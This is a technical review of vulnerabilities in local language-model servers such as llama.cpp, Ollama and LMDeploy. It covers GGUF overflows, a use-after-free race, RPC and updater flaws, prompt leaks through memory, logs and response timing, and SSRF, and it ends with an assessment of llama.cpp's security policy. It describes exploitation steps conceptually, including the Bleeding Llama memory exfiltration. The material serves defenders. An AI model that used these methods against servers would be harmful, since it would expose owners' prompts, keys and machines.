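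A file can also pass the parser and overflow a buffer later. GitHub's *Buffer Overflow in llama.cpp via Malicious GGUF Model* (2025) describes a bug in the code that loads the vocabulary, the table that matches pieces of text to token numbers. Before copying a token's text, this code checked that it would fit in the destination buffer. But it first converted the token's length to a 32-bit signed number, whose largest value is about 2.1 billion, so a length of 3 billion became about −1.3 billion. No buffer is shorter than a negative length, so the check passed and the program copied all 3 billion bytes into a small buffer. Build b5662 fixed this in June 2025.

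Some reports describe less serious problems. *Security Advisory* (2026), a message on oss-security, lists six weaknesses in GGUF readers. Its author rates the missing upper limit on array alignment as critical, but the resulting overflow affects only 32-bit systems, which few people use for language models. The parser also accepts strings of up to 1 GB, so a malicious file could exhaust the computer's memory, although this limit does rule out the 3-billion-byte token described above. The author published the list on the day of the audit, before the maintainers could confirm or dispute it.

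Another entry, OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026), covers a file that an attacker can use to crash llama.cpp b5693 or earlier. The file triggers an assertion, a check that deliberately stops the program when something is wrong. If the assertion works as intended, the program stops before it does anything worse.

### What 12 million clean runs can show

Ibrahim and colleagues, however, tested the GGUF parser and found no flaws. They made malformed files by changing the array sizes, offsets, dimensions and header fields of valid models. The parser rejected them all. They then ran the fuzzer AFL++ for 24 hours. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. AFL++ keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and uses them as starting points for further changes.

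AFL++ ran the parser more than 12 million times, or about 139 times a second. The researchers had built the parser with AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which can detect many memory errors that don't cause a crash. Neither tool reported a problem, and the parser accepted no malformed files.

A fuzzer can prove that a bug exists by finding an input that causes a crash, but a run that finds nothing shows only that the inputs it tried were harmless. If the 12 million inputs had been a random sample of possible files, a common rule of thumb, three divided by the number of trials, would give 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 4 million files trigger a detectable error. But an attacker doesn't choose files at random and needs only one harmful file.

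Random changes to a model file rarely trigger CVE-2025-53630, because the first array has to be enormous, the second array's position has to match the first one's size exactly, and the two sizes together have to exceed 2⁶⁴ by a small amount. Changing just one of these numbers usually produces a file that the parser rejects. Fuzzers have techniques for getting past exact comparisons, but these don't always work. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer doesn't normally report this kind of overflow, because C++ defines what happens when an unsigned number wraps around. AddressSanitizer would catch the error only if the program later used the misplaced array.

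The campaign also provides very little evidence about the code that runs after the parser, because none of the malformed files reached it. The vocabulary bug was in that code.

The clean result is consistent with the earlier flaws because llama.cpp had fixed the overflows with CVE numbers described above by mid-2026, so a test of a recent build wouldn't find them. The result is decent evidence that a corrupted download won't harm an up-to-date server, but much weaker evidence that the server is safe from a file made by someone who has read the source code and knows which numbers have to match.

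### The use after free in llama-server

In August 2026, Tokarev and Itach published ten findings in llama.cpp from their work for the security company Cyera, which had earlier found CVE-2026-7482, the Ollama flaw that exposes memory. The two highest-scoring new findings, CVE-2026-43631 and CVE-2026-43632, come from `--sleep-idle-seconds`, an option meant to save memory. If the owner sets it, llama-server unloads the model after that many seconds without a request and reloads it when the next one arrives.

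The error depends on two threads doing things in an unlucky order:

1. A request arrives. An HTTP thread checks that the server is awake, then releases the lock that protects this check.
2. The thread starts to parse the request, which takes longer if the request is large.
3. The main thread decides that the server has been idle for long enough and frees the model's memory, including the vocabulary. It doesn't clear the pointer that the HTTP threads use to find the vocabulary.
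4. The HTTP thread finishes parsing and follows that pointer to convert the text into tokens.

This is a use-after-free bug, meaning the program reads memory it has already freed, which may now hold something else. If an attacker has filled that memory with their own data, the server treats the data as part of its vocabulary.

On Linux, Tokarev and Itach sent many messages of about the same size as the freed block so that one might land in the same place. This worked about once in every 100 attempts, and the server then tried to read from an address they had put in the message. They stopped there, so the success rate is only a rough estimate.

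Choosing where in memory a program reads is a serious step, but it isn't enough to let an attacker run code. The attacker would also have to defeat address space layout randomisation (ASLR), in which the operating system loads programs at unpredictable addresses, and build a fake vocabulary that the server could keep using without crashing. Tokarev and Itach did neither, and they say that macOS makes even the first step much harder.

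The official CVE description, VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026), states that attackers can execute arbitrary code without logging in. A CISA assessment in the same CVE record, dated 7 August, rates the technical impact as "total" but lists exploitation as "none". Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* also mentions code execution, limited to the privileges of the server process, and adds that the attacker must hit a narrow time window.

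These accounts are compatible if the CVE record describes the worst plausible outcome and Cyera's post describes what its researchers achieved. An owner should plan for the worst outcome, because attackers can build on published work. But the CVE record is not proof that someone has taken over a llama-server this way.

The attack is also slow because the server must become idle before each attempt. With a five-minute idle timeout, 100 attempts would take more than eight hours, and longer if other users' requests restarted the countdown. Failed attempts can crash the server, so Tokarev and Itach suggest treating repeated crashes after idle periods as a possible sign of an attack. An attacker could still try overnight on a shared server that restarts automatically after crashes.

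CVE-2026-43632 is the same use-after-free error, triggered by different requests. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free in Tokenization Endpoints* (2026) lists six functions, including `/tokenize` and `/apply-template`, that read the vocabulary directly on an HTTP thread instead of going through the task queue. According to Tokarev and Itach, this makes the timing needed to trigger the error easier to achieve. Leaving `--sleep-idle-seconds` off prevents both vulnerabilities.

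### Cyera's other eight findings

For someone with default settings, CVE-2026-43628 matters more than the use after free, though its likely effect is milder. The flaw is in the DRY sampler, which discourages the model from repeating itself. A client can set a number that controls how much repetition to allow, and the server didn't reject extreme negative values. A calculation with such a value makes the server read memory before the start of a buffer. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b3978–b9058 Integer Underflow via DRY Sampler* (2026) says that one request can crash the server for everyone connected to it, or distort the probabilities it uses to pick tokens.

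That record also shows why scores need checking. Its description involves an HTTP request from a client that hasn't logged in, but its score of 8.5 is based on a local attack in which a user takes part. A web page that gets past the browser's restrictions could also send the request.

Two vulnerabilities involve saved conversation state, which llama-server writes to a folder if the owner sets `--slot-save-path`. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp b4882–b9058 Buffer Overflow in KV Cache State Restore* (2026) describes CVE-2026-43629, in which a crafted state file makes the server write past the end of a buffer, which could lead to code execution. OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* describes an out-of-bounds read that makes the server put memory addresses in its logs.

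Those addresses could help an attacker get around ASLR, which is one of the two steps missing from the attack on the idle server. Some builds had both flaws. But the attacker would need to write a file to the state folder, have the server load it, read the server's logs and send requests at the right moment. A program running under the owner's account may be able to do all of this, but it usually has the owner's rights already. Having both flaws is more worrying if the server runs under a separate account and other users share its state folder.

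CVE-2026-43627 also involves an undersized buffer. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43627* (2026), a function that prepares memory for a batch of tokens multiplies several numbers without checking for overflow. An attacker can exploit this only through a program that passes their numbers to the function unchecked, so the risk depends on the application built around llama.cpp.

The remaining four are in sample code that showed Android developers how to use llama.cpp, which dozens of projects copied:

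- In CVE-2026-70640, one thread can free the model's working memory while another is still using it, as VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b1886–b7445 Race Condition Use-After-Free via llama-android.cpp* explains.
- CVE-2026-43622 is a mismatch between the methods for reserving and releasing memory, which VulnCheck says can damage the program's record of which memory is free.
- CVE-2026-70638 is an overflow in calculating a buffer's size, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-70638* (2026) names a malicious model file as one way to trigger it.
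- CVE-2026-70639 lets a corrupt or incomplete model file crash the app, according to VulnCheck.

Tokarev and Itach demonstrated code execution on Android with CVE-2026-70640, a use after free in llama.cpp. The attack was easier there because a benchmark function gave them a long window of time and Android offered other ways to learn memory addresses. Android runs each app in its own sandbox, so their code could read the app's private files and saved credentials but couldn't run ordinary shell commands. On a laptop, the same kind of attack on a server running under the owner's account would also reach the owner's SSH keys.

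### Which builds have the fixes

Builds newer than those listed in these CVE records may still be vulnerable. VulnCheck lists builds b7492 to b9060 as affected by the use after free, but b9060 was only the latest build at the time. On 1 June 2026, Tokarev and Itach checked build b9445 and found five of the ten flaws still unpatched, including both versions of the use after free. They published their own patches for all five.

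CVE-2026-43630 had a fix by then. Build b7446 of llama.cpp had also removed the old Android sample, but apps that copied the code keep its flaws until their developers replace it. Tokarev and Itach consider the Android race condition only partly fixed, because the new sample still lacks locks in its C++ code.

What has happened since is less clear. In September, Debian's *CVE-2026-43631* page listed its llama.cpp package as "undetermined", meaning Debian hadn't established whether the package was vulnerable. An owner who wants to use `--sleep-idle-seconds` therefore can't rely on a high build number and has to check that the code contains a fix.

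### Flaws in the RPC server

llama.cpp can split a large model across several computers with a separate program called rpc-server. RPC stands for remote procedure call, a way for one machine to ask another to run a function. The main machine sends weight arrays and calculations over the network, and rpc-server runs them on its own processor or graphics card. The owner has to start this program separately, so an ordinary llama-server isn't exposed to its flaws.

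Each array that rpc-server receives over the network comes with a number identifying the buffer that should hold it. The server normally checks that the array fits within that buffer, but in CVE-2026-34159 it skipped the check if the number was 0. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) says that an attacker could then read and write any part of the process's memory. Other messages revealed memory addresses, which let the attacker bypass ASLR. Together, these flaws let anyone who could connect to the program's port execute code, without a password, user action or precise timing.

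This makes it much more dangerous than the use after free for anyone who runs rpc-server on a shared network. Build b8492 fixed it, but Averlon's *CVE-2026-39909* describes a second flaw that lasted until b8585. An attacker could store a calculation on the server, free the memory it used, fill that memory with their own data, and run the calculation again.

A year earlier, in *Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server*, Rohlf (2025) argued that the server's main problem was its design, which lacked authentication and sandboxing. The server identified buffers by raw memory addresses, which it sent to clients. Rohlf submitted a change that replaced these addresses with random numbers, but noted that many other leaks remained. The maintainers had documented that the server was insecure and had stopped issuing security advisories for it until they had more confidence in it.

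Rohlf also fuzzed the RPC server, and it crashed immediately. Most of the first crashes came from sending commands in the wrong order or declaring an impossibly large message size, and Rohlf judged them unexploitable. Fuzzing results can therefore make a program look more or less dangerous than it is. Still, the GGUF parser went a full day of fuzzing without crashing, which suggests that the RPC code had been tested much less.

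### Updates for Ollama on Windows

An update replaces the server's code, so a malicious update can run an attacker's code without exploiting a memory-safety error. Programs usually guard against this by checking a digital signature that only the real developer can produce. HTTPS protects the download in transit, but a signature also protects the user if someone has replaced the file on the download server.

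Ollama's function for checking update files on Windows reported success whatever the file contained. Anyone who could control the response to an update request could therefore supply their own program, and Ollama would accept it as a new version. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency response team, published the flaw as CVE-2026-42248 on 29 April and says other platforms didn't have it.

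A second flaw, CVE-2026-42249, let the same attacker choose where the file went. Ollama built the file's path from text in the HTTP response without checking it. In a path, `..` means the folder above, so the attacker could use a series of them to save the file in any folder the user can write to, such as the Windows Startup folder, whose programs run each time the user logs in.

Ollama's documentation says updates install when the user clicks to restart, but CERT Polska says Ollama installs them silently. The difference hardly matters when both flaws are combined, because the attacker can then put a program in the Startup folder, and Windows will run it at the next login without a click. The program runs with the user's ordinary rights, and stopping Ollama doesn't remove it.

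Controlling the update response is the hard part of the attack. If the connection uses HTTPS correctly, the attacker needs more than access to the same Wi-Fi network, such as control of the distribution service or a false certificate that the victim's computer trusts. Breaking into the distribution service is difficult, but it could let the attacker reach a very large number of users at once.

An attacker who controls the server's updates supplies the server program itself, whereas a model provider supplies data to the server and a network client sends it requests. This attacker is not among the five adversaries in the laptop's threat model. An owner who lets any program update itself should add whoever controls its updates.

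CERT Polska confirmed both flaws in Ollama versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 and didn't test others. The maintainers hadn't told it which versions were affected, and its advisory doesn't list a fixed version. Ollama had reached version 0.30 by June, but that alone doesn't show that the updater now checks signatures.

### Adversaries, preconditions and fixes

For several of these flaws, an owner can remove the precondition even if the patch status is unclear.

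| Class | Adversary | Precondition | Patch status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle files | Malicious model provider | A Python program loads the file without restrictions | Part of the format; PyTorch restricts loading by default since 2.6 |
| Templates in SGLang (CVE-2026-5760) | Malicious model provider | The owner loads the model, and a client sends a reranking request | Versions before 0.5.11 affected |
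| GGUF overflows (CVE-2025-53630, CVE-2026-33298, CVE-2026-27940) | Malicious model provider | An older build loads the file | Fixed in b5854, b7824 and b8146 |
| GGUF vocabulary loading | Malicious model provider | An older build loads the file | Fixed in b5662 |
| llama-server use after free (CVE-2026-43631, CVE-2026-43632) | Network client | `--sleep-idle-seconds` is on, and a request arrives at the right moment | Unpatched in b9445 on 1 June 2026; Debian's status for the first was undetermined in September |
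| llama-server crash (CVE-2026-43628) | Network client, or a web page that gets past the browser | The client can send a completion request | Affected up to at least b9058; Cyera published a patch |
| RPC server (CVE-2026-34159, CVE-2026-39909) | Network client | rpc-server is running and the client can reach its port | Fixed in b8492 and b8585 |
| Ollama updates on Windows (CVE-2026-42248, CVE-2026-42249) | Someone who controls the update response | Ollama for Windows checks for an update | Confirmed in 0.12.10 to 0.17.5; CERT Polska names no fixed version |

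## How prompts, keys and files leak from the server

An attacker can steal data from an inference server without running code on its machine. The server's memory holds recent prompts, the text of any documents in them, and the environment variables it started with, which may include API keys. Logs and saved conversations on disk contain some of the same text. In 2026, researchers showed that a stranger could copy parts of Ollama's memory with three web requests, that llama-server keeps readable prompts in memory after answering them, and that one llama-server client could load another's saved conversation.

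These leaks can expose personal files that the server never opened. If a code editor reads a contract and sends its text to the model, that text passes through the server's memory like any other prompt. Leaving llama-server's file tools off doesn't prevent this, because the editor opened the file.

### How a model file can copy Ollama's memory

CVE-2026-7482 is a flaw in how Ollama converted models before version 0.17.1. Ollama can quantise a GGUF model that a client uploads, storing its weights with less precision to make it smaller. The file gives the dimensions of each weight array, and Ollama multiplied these to work out how many numbers to convert. It didn't check whether the file contained that many.

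Ollama's developers write it mostly in Go, a language that normally stops a program from reading past the end of a buffer. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) traces the flaw to the one place where Ollama used Go's `unsafe` package, which turns that protection off. The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker uploads a small GGUF file that claims to hold an array of one million 16-bit numbers.
2. They ask Ollama to make a model from the file, converted to 32-bit numbers. Ollama reads two million bytes, starting with the file's real data and continuing into whatever lies next to it in memory.
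3. Ollama saves the converted numbers as a new model. The attacker has given this model a name that contains the web address of their own server.
4. They ask Ollama to upload the model, and Ollama sends it to that address.

Converting from a 16-bit to a 32-bit format loses no information, so the attacker can reverse it and recover the original bytes. Most quantisation discards detail, which would garble the stolen text.

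In Cyera's demonstration, three people were using the same server, and the stolen model file contained their prompts, system prompts from other models and the server's environment variables. Cyera also warns about coding agents connected to Ollama, because everything their tools return, including file contents, passes through the same memory.

Cyera says an attacker can extract the process's entire memory, but the demonstration doesn't show that much. Each attempt returns only the memory after the buffer, though an attacker can claim a larger array or try again. MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) also rates the possible effect on availability as high, which suggests that reading too far can crash the server.

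The attacker is a network client, which needs no password but can reach Ollama only if the owner has changed its default address. A web page that got past the browser's restrictions could make the same three requests. A malicious model provider would gain much less, because the stolen data would stay on the owner's disk unless someone uploaded or shared the converted model.

### A security fix that the release notes left out

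Cyera reported the flaw to Ollama on 2 February 2026. Ollama replied with a proposed fix on 25 February, and *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) dates the release of version 0.17.1 to the same day. The new code checks that each array fits inside the file before reading it, and the quantiser checks the length again.

The release notes didn't mention any of this. *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, from the US Defense Department's software container collection, Iron Bank, reproduces them. They list six changes, including support for another family of models and a setting to stop automatic update downloads, but no security fix. Iron Bank updated directly from version 0.12.11 to 0.24.0, so it seems to have kept a vulnerable version until after the flaw became public.

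Cyera had warned Ollama about this on 26 February, arguing that users would not know the update was urgent. Ollama had asked Cyera to obtain a CVE. Cyera applied on 2 March to MITRE, which maintains the CVE list, and still had no result by 26 April, when it turned to Echo, which can also assign CVEs. Echo assigned one two days later. Cyera published its technical report on 2 May, and MITRE's record is dated 4 May.

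More than nine weeks passed between the fix and the public warning. Fixing a flaw quietly can keep attackers from noticing it, but anyone could have found this one by comparing Ollama's public code before and after the fix. Automatic updates may have protected many desktop users in the meantime. Linux owners update Ollama by hand, and a list of new models gave them little reason to do so quickly.

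Updating doesn't undo an earlier leak. According to NewMaxx, the attack causes no crash and leaves no errors in the server's log, so an owner can't rule out a leak by checking the log. Cyera advises anyone whose server was reachable from the internet to replace the keys and passwords it held in memory.

CISA knew of no attacks using CVE-2026-7482 when MITRE published the record. Later evidence is suggestive but inconclusive. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* reports that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 exposed Ollama servers on 10 November 2026, and that 4,209 of them had model names that looked like traces of unauthorised activity. An attack through the flaw could leave a model with a strange name, but so could other misuse of an open server.

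A related flaw, CVE-2026-5757, may also remain. It lets an attacker read and write outside a buffer in the same part of Ollama. CERT/CC published it on 22 April, and when NewMaxx wrote on 10 May, neither Ollama nor CERT/CC had said publicly whether version 0.17.1 fixed it.

### Prompts that stay in memory after the answer

How much an attacker can steal from memory depends on how long prompts stay there. Ibrahim and colleagues measured this in a wider study of local servers. They divided the software into four boundaries, each of which can fail separately:

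| Boundary | How it can fail | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | A malformed model file compromises the server as it loads | A malicious model provider |
| Lifetime | Prompts stay in memory after the server has answered | Another program on the same account |
| Persistence | An application saves prompts to disk | Another program on the same account |
| Isolation | One client obtains another client's data | A network client with a valid API key |

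The integrity tests included the day of fuzzing that found no errors in llama.cpp's GGUF parser. That result does not apply to Ollama's separate conversion code, where Cyera found the flaw.

For the other boundaries, the researchers put a new random identifier in each prompt. They first checked that it didn't already appear in the place they planned to search. If they found it there later, they knew which request it had come from, because the chance of the same identifier arising by accident is negligible.

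After llama-server answered a prompt, its memory still contained 13 or 14 readable copies of it. After a single server process had run sessions for 12 users, one after another, prompts from 11 of them could be recovered. There were 110 copies in all, in about 10.8 MB of text.

The researchers used a debugger to trace the copies to ordinary request handling, in which several steps copy the text. When a string outgrows its buffer, the server also copies it to a larger one and leaves the old contents behind. When the server frees memory, the allocator (the code that manages the program's memory) keeps it for reuse without erasing it, so the text stays there until something overwrites it.

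Using a graphics card doesn't keep prompts out of main memory, because the main processor still prepares them. With part of the Qwen3.5 model running on a card, nine markers that researchers had planted remained in main memory after one request and were still there after ten idle seconds. Two requests later, the researchers could recover all 16 planted markers. They found none in the process's memory after stopping the server, though they couldn't tell whether the operating system had erased the physical memory.

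They also tried to fix the problem by patching llama-server to erase some of this data after use. The patch cleared selected text buffers and the KV cache, which stores the model's intermediate calculations for each token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation.

| After 12 users' sessions | Original server | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Readable copies | 110 | 78 |
| Recovered text | 10.8 MB | 3.4 MB |
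| Users with recoverable prompts | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

The patch removed more than two thirds of the text but protected none of the 11 users, since one surviving copy is enough to reveal a prompt. Clearing the KV cache changed the average response time by less than 0.6 percent, but the researchers timed only this part of the clean-up. Erasing every copy would require changes throughout the server, and the effect on response time is unknown.

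### What another program on the same account gains

The memory results assume a program that runs under the owner's account and can read the server's memory. Ibrahim and colleagues don't discuss how the operating system limits this. On Ubuntu, which they used, an ordinary program by default can't read the memory of a process it didn't start. macOS also restricts this, while Windows is generally more permissive between programs run by the same user. A browser extension normally can't read another process's memory on any of these systems.

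The results are therefore good evidence that the prompts are there, but weaker evidence that a typical program on the account could get them. Environment variables are easier to get because, on Linux, a program can normally read the ones that another process on the same account started with, even if it can't read the rest of that process's memory.

A program that reads the server's memory gains only text it couldn't already get from files, such as a password pasted into a chat, a document that macOS blocks it from opening, or a prompt from someone using the server over the network. This is a modest gain on a laptop with one user, but on a server shared by an office it could include everyone's recent work.

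Leftover prompts are more serious when the server also has a flaw like CVE-2026-7482, because the attacker then needs no access to the account. Ibrahim and colleagues measured llama-server, so Ollama may keep a different number of copies. Cyera's demonstration shows that Ollama does keep some.

### Prompts in LM Studio's log

Restarting the server clears its process memory but not its log files. Ibrahim and colleagues tested LM Studio 0.4.21 with its default settings and found their prompts in a plain-text log, where some had been for days. The `logSensitiveData` setting was on. After the researchers turned it off in `http-server-config.json` and restarted LM Studio, new prompts no longer appeared in any of the files they searched.

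Researchers found no prompts in the files of Ollama 0.20.5 and saw no outgoing connections in the 205 Ollama sessions they monitored. A similar test of LM Studio found no prompts leaving the machine. These tests give no sign that either program secretly sent prompts to its maker, so the log is a local risk.

The log is a much easier target than the server's memory because a program on the same account only has to open a file. That file may also end up in a backup or on a stolen disk. If a Mac user asks LM Studio about a contract in the protected Documents folder, a program without access to that folder might still be able to read the contract's text in the log. The researchers tested on Linux, so they didn't check this.

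Deleting a sensitive chat also leaves the log's copy in place, though a user might assume that the text is gone. Other versions of either program may behave differently, so an owner with confidential prompts should search the program's folders for a distinctive phrase, much as the researchers did.

### Loading another client's conversation

People who share a llama-server can each have their own API key, but the keys don't keep their saved conversations separate. If the owner turns on `--slot-save-path`, clients can save the state of a conversation and restore it later. The server checks that the client has a valid key, but not whether that client saved the state it requests.

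Ibrahim and colleagues had one client save a conversation containing a secret, then had a second client with a different key ask the server to restore it. The server did so in all 200 trials, 50 with each of four models. The researchers controlled both clients and knew how to identify the saved state, which a real attacker would have to learn or guess.

Restoring the state doesn't immediately show the attacker any text. In the tests, the second client then asked the model to continue the conversation, and the answer included the secret in 126 of 200 trials. Gemma and Qwen repeated it every time, Nemotron half the time, and Phi-4 once in 50 trials. Phi-4's low rate is weak protection, because the server had already restored the conversation for the attacker, and a different question might reveal more of it.

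This attack matters most in a small company that gives each person a separate key and assumes this keeps their work separate. If everyone has the same key, or no key, the server has no separation to enforce. The attack doesn't affect someone who uses the server alone.

### Guessing a prompt from the response time

A client can also time the server's responses to check whether another client has already sent a prompt with a particular beginning, even if the server hasn't saved any conversations. This works because llama-server can reuse its calculations when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, so it starts answering sooner.

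For each model, Ibrahim and colleagues timed 50 requests whose beginnings were in the cache and 50 whose beginnings were not:

| Model | Time to first token, cached | Time to first token, not cached |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 318 ms | 2,998 ms |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 20 ms | 786 ms |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47 ms | 1,150 ms |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 35 ms | 980 ms |

The two groups didn't overlap for any model, so a simple cut-off time could classify every request correctly. This was also true over a real internet connection with an average round trip of 78 ms. In simulations, the attack still worked perfectly with random delays typical of home broadband. It became unreliable only on a very congested network, where Phi-4 was still fairly easy to distinguish.

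The attacker learns only whether a guess is right. Suppose a law firm's staff all use a standard prompt that begins "Summarise our file on", followed by a client's name. A colleague with a valid key could try a list of names, and the fast responses would reveal which clients the firm had been working on. This method is much less useful against a long, unpredictable message, because the guess has to match from the beginning.

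An attacker's guess can itself enter the cache, so repeating it may produce a fast response even if it was wrong. The researchers compared prompts whose whole beginning was cached with prompts whose beginning was not. An attacker guessing unknown text one word at a time would have to detect much smaller timing differences.

The study assumes a client with a valid key, but a web page might be able to make similar measurements against a server that doesn't require one. Even if the browser prevents the page from reading the server's response, the page may still be able to time it.

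### Getting the server to contact internal addresses

The last step of the Ollama attack makes the server send stolen data to the attacker. In server-side request forgery, the attacker instead makes the server contact internal addresses, which can expose data that the inference server never held.

LMDeploy, a toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory for serving language models, had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-33626, with a CVSS score of 7.5 (The Hacker News, 2026). Some of the models that LMDeploy runs can answer questions about images. If a client's request includes an image's web address, the server downloads the image. Before version 0.12.3, LMDeploy didn't check whether the address belonged to a public website or to something on the server's own machine or network.

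Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack on the company's own decoy server. The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes. In the first, the attacker asked the server to load an "image" from the internal address where an Amazon cloud machine gets its access credentials. Other requests tried a database port on the loopback address and an outside service that would tell the attacker if the server connected to it. The attacker then asked for a list of the server's functions, tried one that disconnects machines working together, and checked three more local ports.

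None of these addresses leads to an image, but the attacker can learn from the errors, which may differ between open and closed ports. How much of a reply the attacker could read is less clear. Sysdig says the server passed what it fetched to the model, but a list of credentials isn't a valid image, and Sysdig doesn't report that the attacker obtained any credentials. Amazon's newer credential service would have blocked this attempt because it first requires a kind of request that the image loader can't send.

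A laptop has no cloud credential service, but it may run a database or a notebook server that relies on the loopback address to block outside connections. A forged request comes from the laptop itself, so it isn't blocked.

The first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page, and about three and a half days after one appeared on LMDeploy's own project page. Sysdig counts from the later date because advisories on individual project pages are hard to search for. An owner who installs updates once a month would have been too late by either count.

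Sysdig knew of no public attack code at the time. The advisory named the vulnerable file and the missing check, which Sysdig says was enough to build an attack, perhaps with the help of an AI model. The use of AI is plausible, but Sysdig gives no evidence of it in this case. A single attack on a decoy doesn't show that anyone broke into a real LMDeploy server.

This case and Ollama's silent fix show why disclosure is difficult. Ollama's release notes contained too little information for owners to act on, but attackers learned enough from LMDeploy's advisory to act within hours. Developers can withhold the technical details at first and still tell owners to update urgently, although attackers can often work out those details from the fix if the software is open source.

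llama-server's `--agent` option turns on a proxy. Unless the proxy refuses internal addresses, a client that can reach it could use it to explore the owner's network without exploiting a bug.

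## How the tools spread before their threats were modelled

llama.cpp's developers discussed security before they gave models access to files and the shell. But in January 2026 they also shortened the list of problems that people could report as vulnerabilities, leaving out experimental features. They added the tools that spring as an experimental feature, and by July they were asking people to report security problems in public. It isn't true that nobody did any threat modelling. A narrower criticism holds up better: the developers treated the loopback address as a safe place for risky features, months after a researcher had shown that web pages could reach it.

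### How llama.cpp handled reports before 2026

Software projects usually ask researchers to report flaws privately, so that developers can fix them before attackers learn of them. This is called coordinated disclosure, and the period of secrecy is an embargo. llama.cpp's developers have shown that they can fix flaws quickly. They learned on 23 January 2024 that the code for reading model files did too little checking, and they released patches on 29 January, according to Willison's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*.

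Published advisories also help people who package software. Debian's bug report on its own package, *llama.cpp* (2025), rated the vocabulary-loading flaw "grave" and named the build that fixed it.

Around the end of 2025, llama.cpp's security policy let anyone privately report a vulnerability in any part of the project. The maintainers, who described themselves as volunteers, asked for at least 90 days to work on a fix. Reporters could use AI to find flaws and write reports if they explained how they had used it and checked the result by hand. The maintainers also linked to an appeal for collaborators to help review private reports, so they were probably already short of reviewers.

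### The January 2026 changes

On 11 January 2026, a maintainer with the username ngxson proposed two changes to the policy, and both took effect that day. In *security* (2026), ngxson wrote that the aim was to "narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability". The rules on AI and on evidence also became stricter around the same time.

| | Around the end of 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
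| Parts of the project covered | All | The core library, the GGML library beneath it, the Python GGUF package and part of the server |
| Excluded from the server | Nothing specific | The web interface, experimental features, features not recommended for untrusted environments, and denial of service |
| Use of AI | Allowed with disclosure and a manual review | Only as an aid; no reports written entirely by AI |
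| Working proof of concept | Not required | Required |
| Time requested for a fix | At least 90 days | At least 90 days |

Denial of service means making a program crash or stop responding. llama.cpp's maintainers asked people to report anything outside the scope as an ordinary public issue, so they might still fix an excluded problem. The covered folders don't include `common`, which contains the chat template parser, even though the template can come from a stranger's model file.

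The discussion of the second change is the best record of the maintainers' reasons. They were planning to let llama-server start MCP servers as child processes, and to add a proxy for MCP servers that browsers couldn't otherwise contact. ngxson considered both features unsafe for public use and did not want "someone spot a problem with MCP and report them as vulnerability". The stated reason was that MCP was meant only for localhost or private deployments.

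Another contributor, ServeurpersoCom, argued that a server listening beyond 127.0.0.1 needed a web server such as Apache or Nginx in front of it to handle logins, encryption and request limits. ngxson replied that the web interface was supposed to work like a desktop app, and that nobody would use it if they had to configure Apache first. ngxson instead proposed requiring an API key whenever the server listened on an address other than 127.0.0.1. This would have been a simple and useful safeguard, but the manual page from that August doesn't describe such a requirement.

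ngxson also wrote that the security programme should cover the server only in public network deployments, and gave the flaw now known as CVE-2026-21869 as an example. A client could send a negative value for `n_discard`, a setting for dropping old tokens when a conversation gets too long. The server didn't check the value and wrote outside its buffer, as Debian's *llama.cpp* (2026) explains.

The policy advises against using llama-server on an untrusted network, but the maintainers would accept private reports about that kind of deployment while not accepting them about some of the riskiest features in the deployment they recommend.

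The exclusion is hard to justify because web pages can attack a loopback server. Duma had reported such attacks to the affected projects in the spring of 2025, well before the change. There was also evidence that people ran llama.cpp beyond localhost. Hou and colleagues had counted more than 4,000 llama.cpp services on the internet in April 2025, and UpGuard's *Analyzing llama.cpp Servers for Prompt Leaks* (2025) examined exposed servers that were leaking their users' prompts.

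### How users learned about the tools

llama.cpp's developers added built-in tools that spring, in build b8553 (pull request 20898). The release notes describe the change in eight short lines, mostly about tidying the code. One line mentions the `--tools all` option, and another mentions a note in the README. None mentions security, but this is weak evidence of carelessness because the lines look like the developers' working notes rather than an announcement for users.

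The tools were off by default, and the manual warned against turning them on in untrusted environments. That warning and the tools' experimental label both matched exclusions in the January policy, so anyone who found a flaw in the tools was supposed to report it publicly from the first day.

Many users may have learned about the tools from Reddit. In late May, someone posted on r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run their own models, under the title "llama.cpp server have built-in native tools (exec_shell, edit_file, etc.)", which Techyon reproduces. The poster evidently expected this to be news to other readers, but we can't tell from the title how many already knew. The build number rose by 575 within a month or two of the tools' release, so even a regular user could easily have missed a line in the README.

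### What the policy covered and what it left out

The early 2026 policy contains parts of a threat model. Compared with the five adversaries in the laptop example, it looks like this:

| Adversary | What the policy offered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| A network client | Private reporting of memory errors in the server, and advice not to expose it to untrusted networks | Which features are dangerous if the server has no API key |
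| A malicious web page | Nothing specific | How a page can reach a loopback server |
| A malicious model provider | Advice to use a sandbox and check file hashes, and private reporting of flaws in the GGUF code | Flaws in the template parser |
| An author of untrusted text | Advice to test models against prompt injection and filter inputs | What an injected instruction could do with tools |
| Another program on the same account | General advice on isolating users who share a machine | Prompts left in memory and logs |

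The developers wrote this text before the tools existed, so they can't be blamed for omitting them. It needed an update when the tools arrived, particularly to its advice on prompt injection, which matters far more once a model can run shell commands.

The policy relies heavily on sandboxing. The maintainers sensibly recommend a sandbox for untrusted models, untrusted inputs and sensitive data, but they leave users to build it and don't say which of the owner's files are at risk without one.

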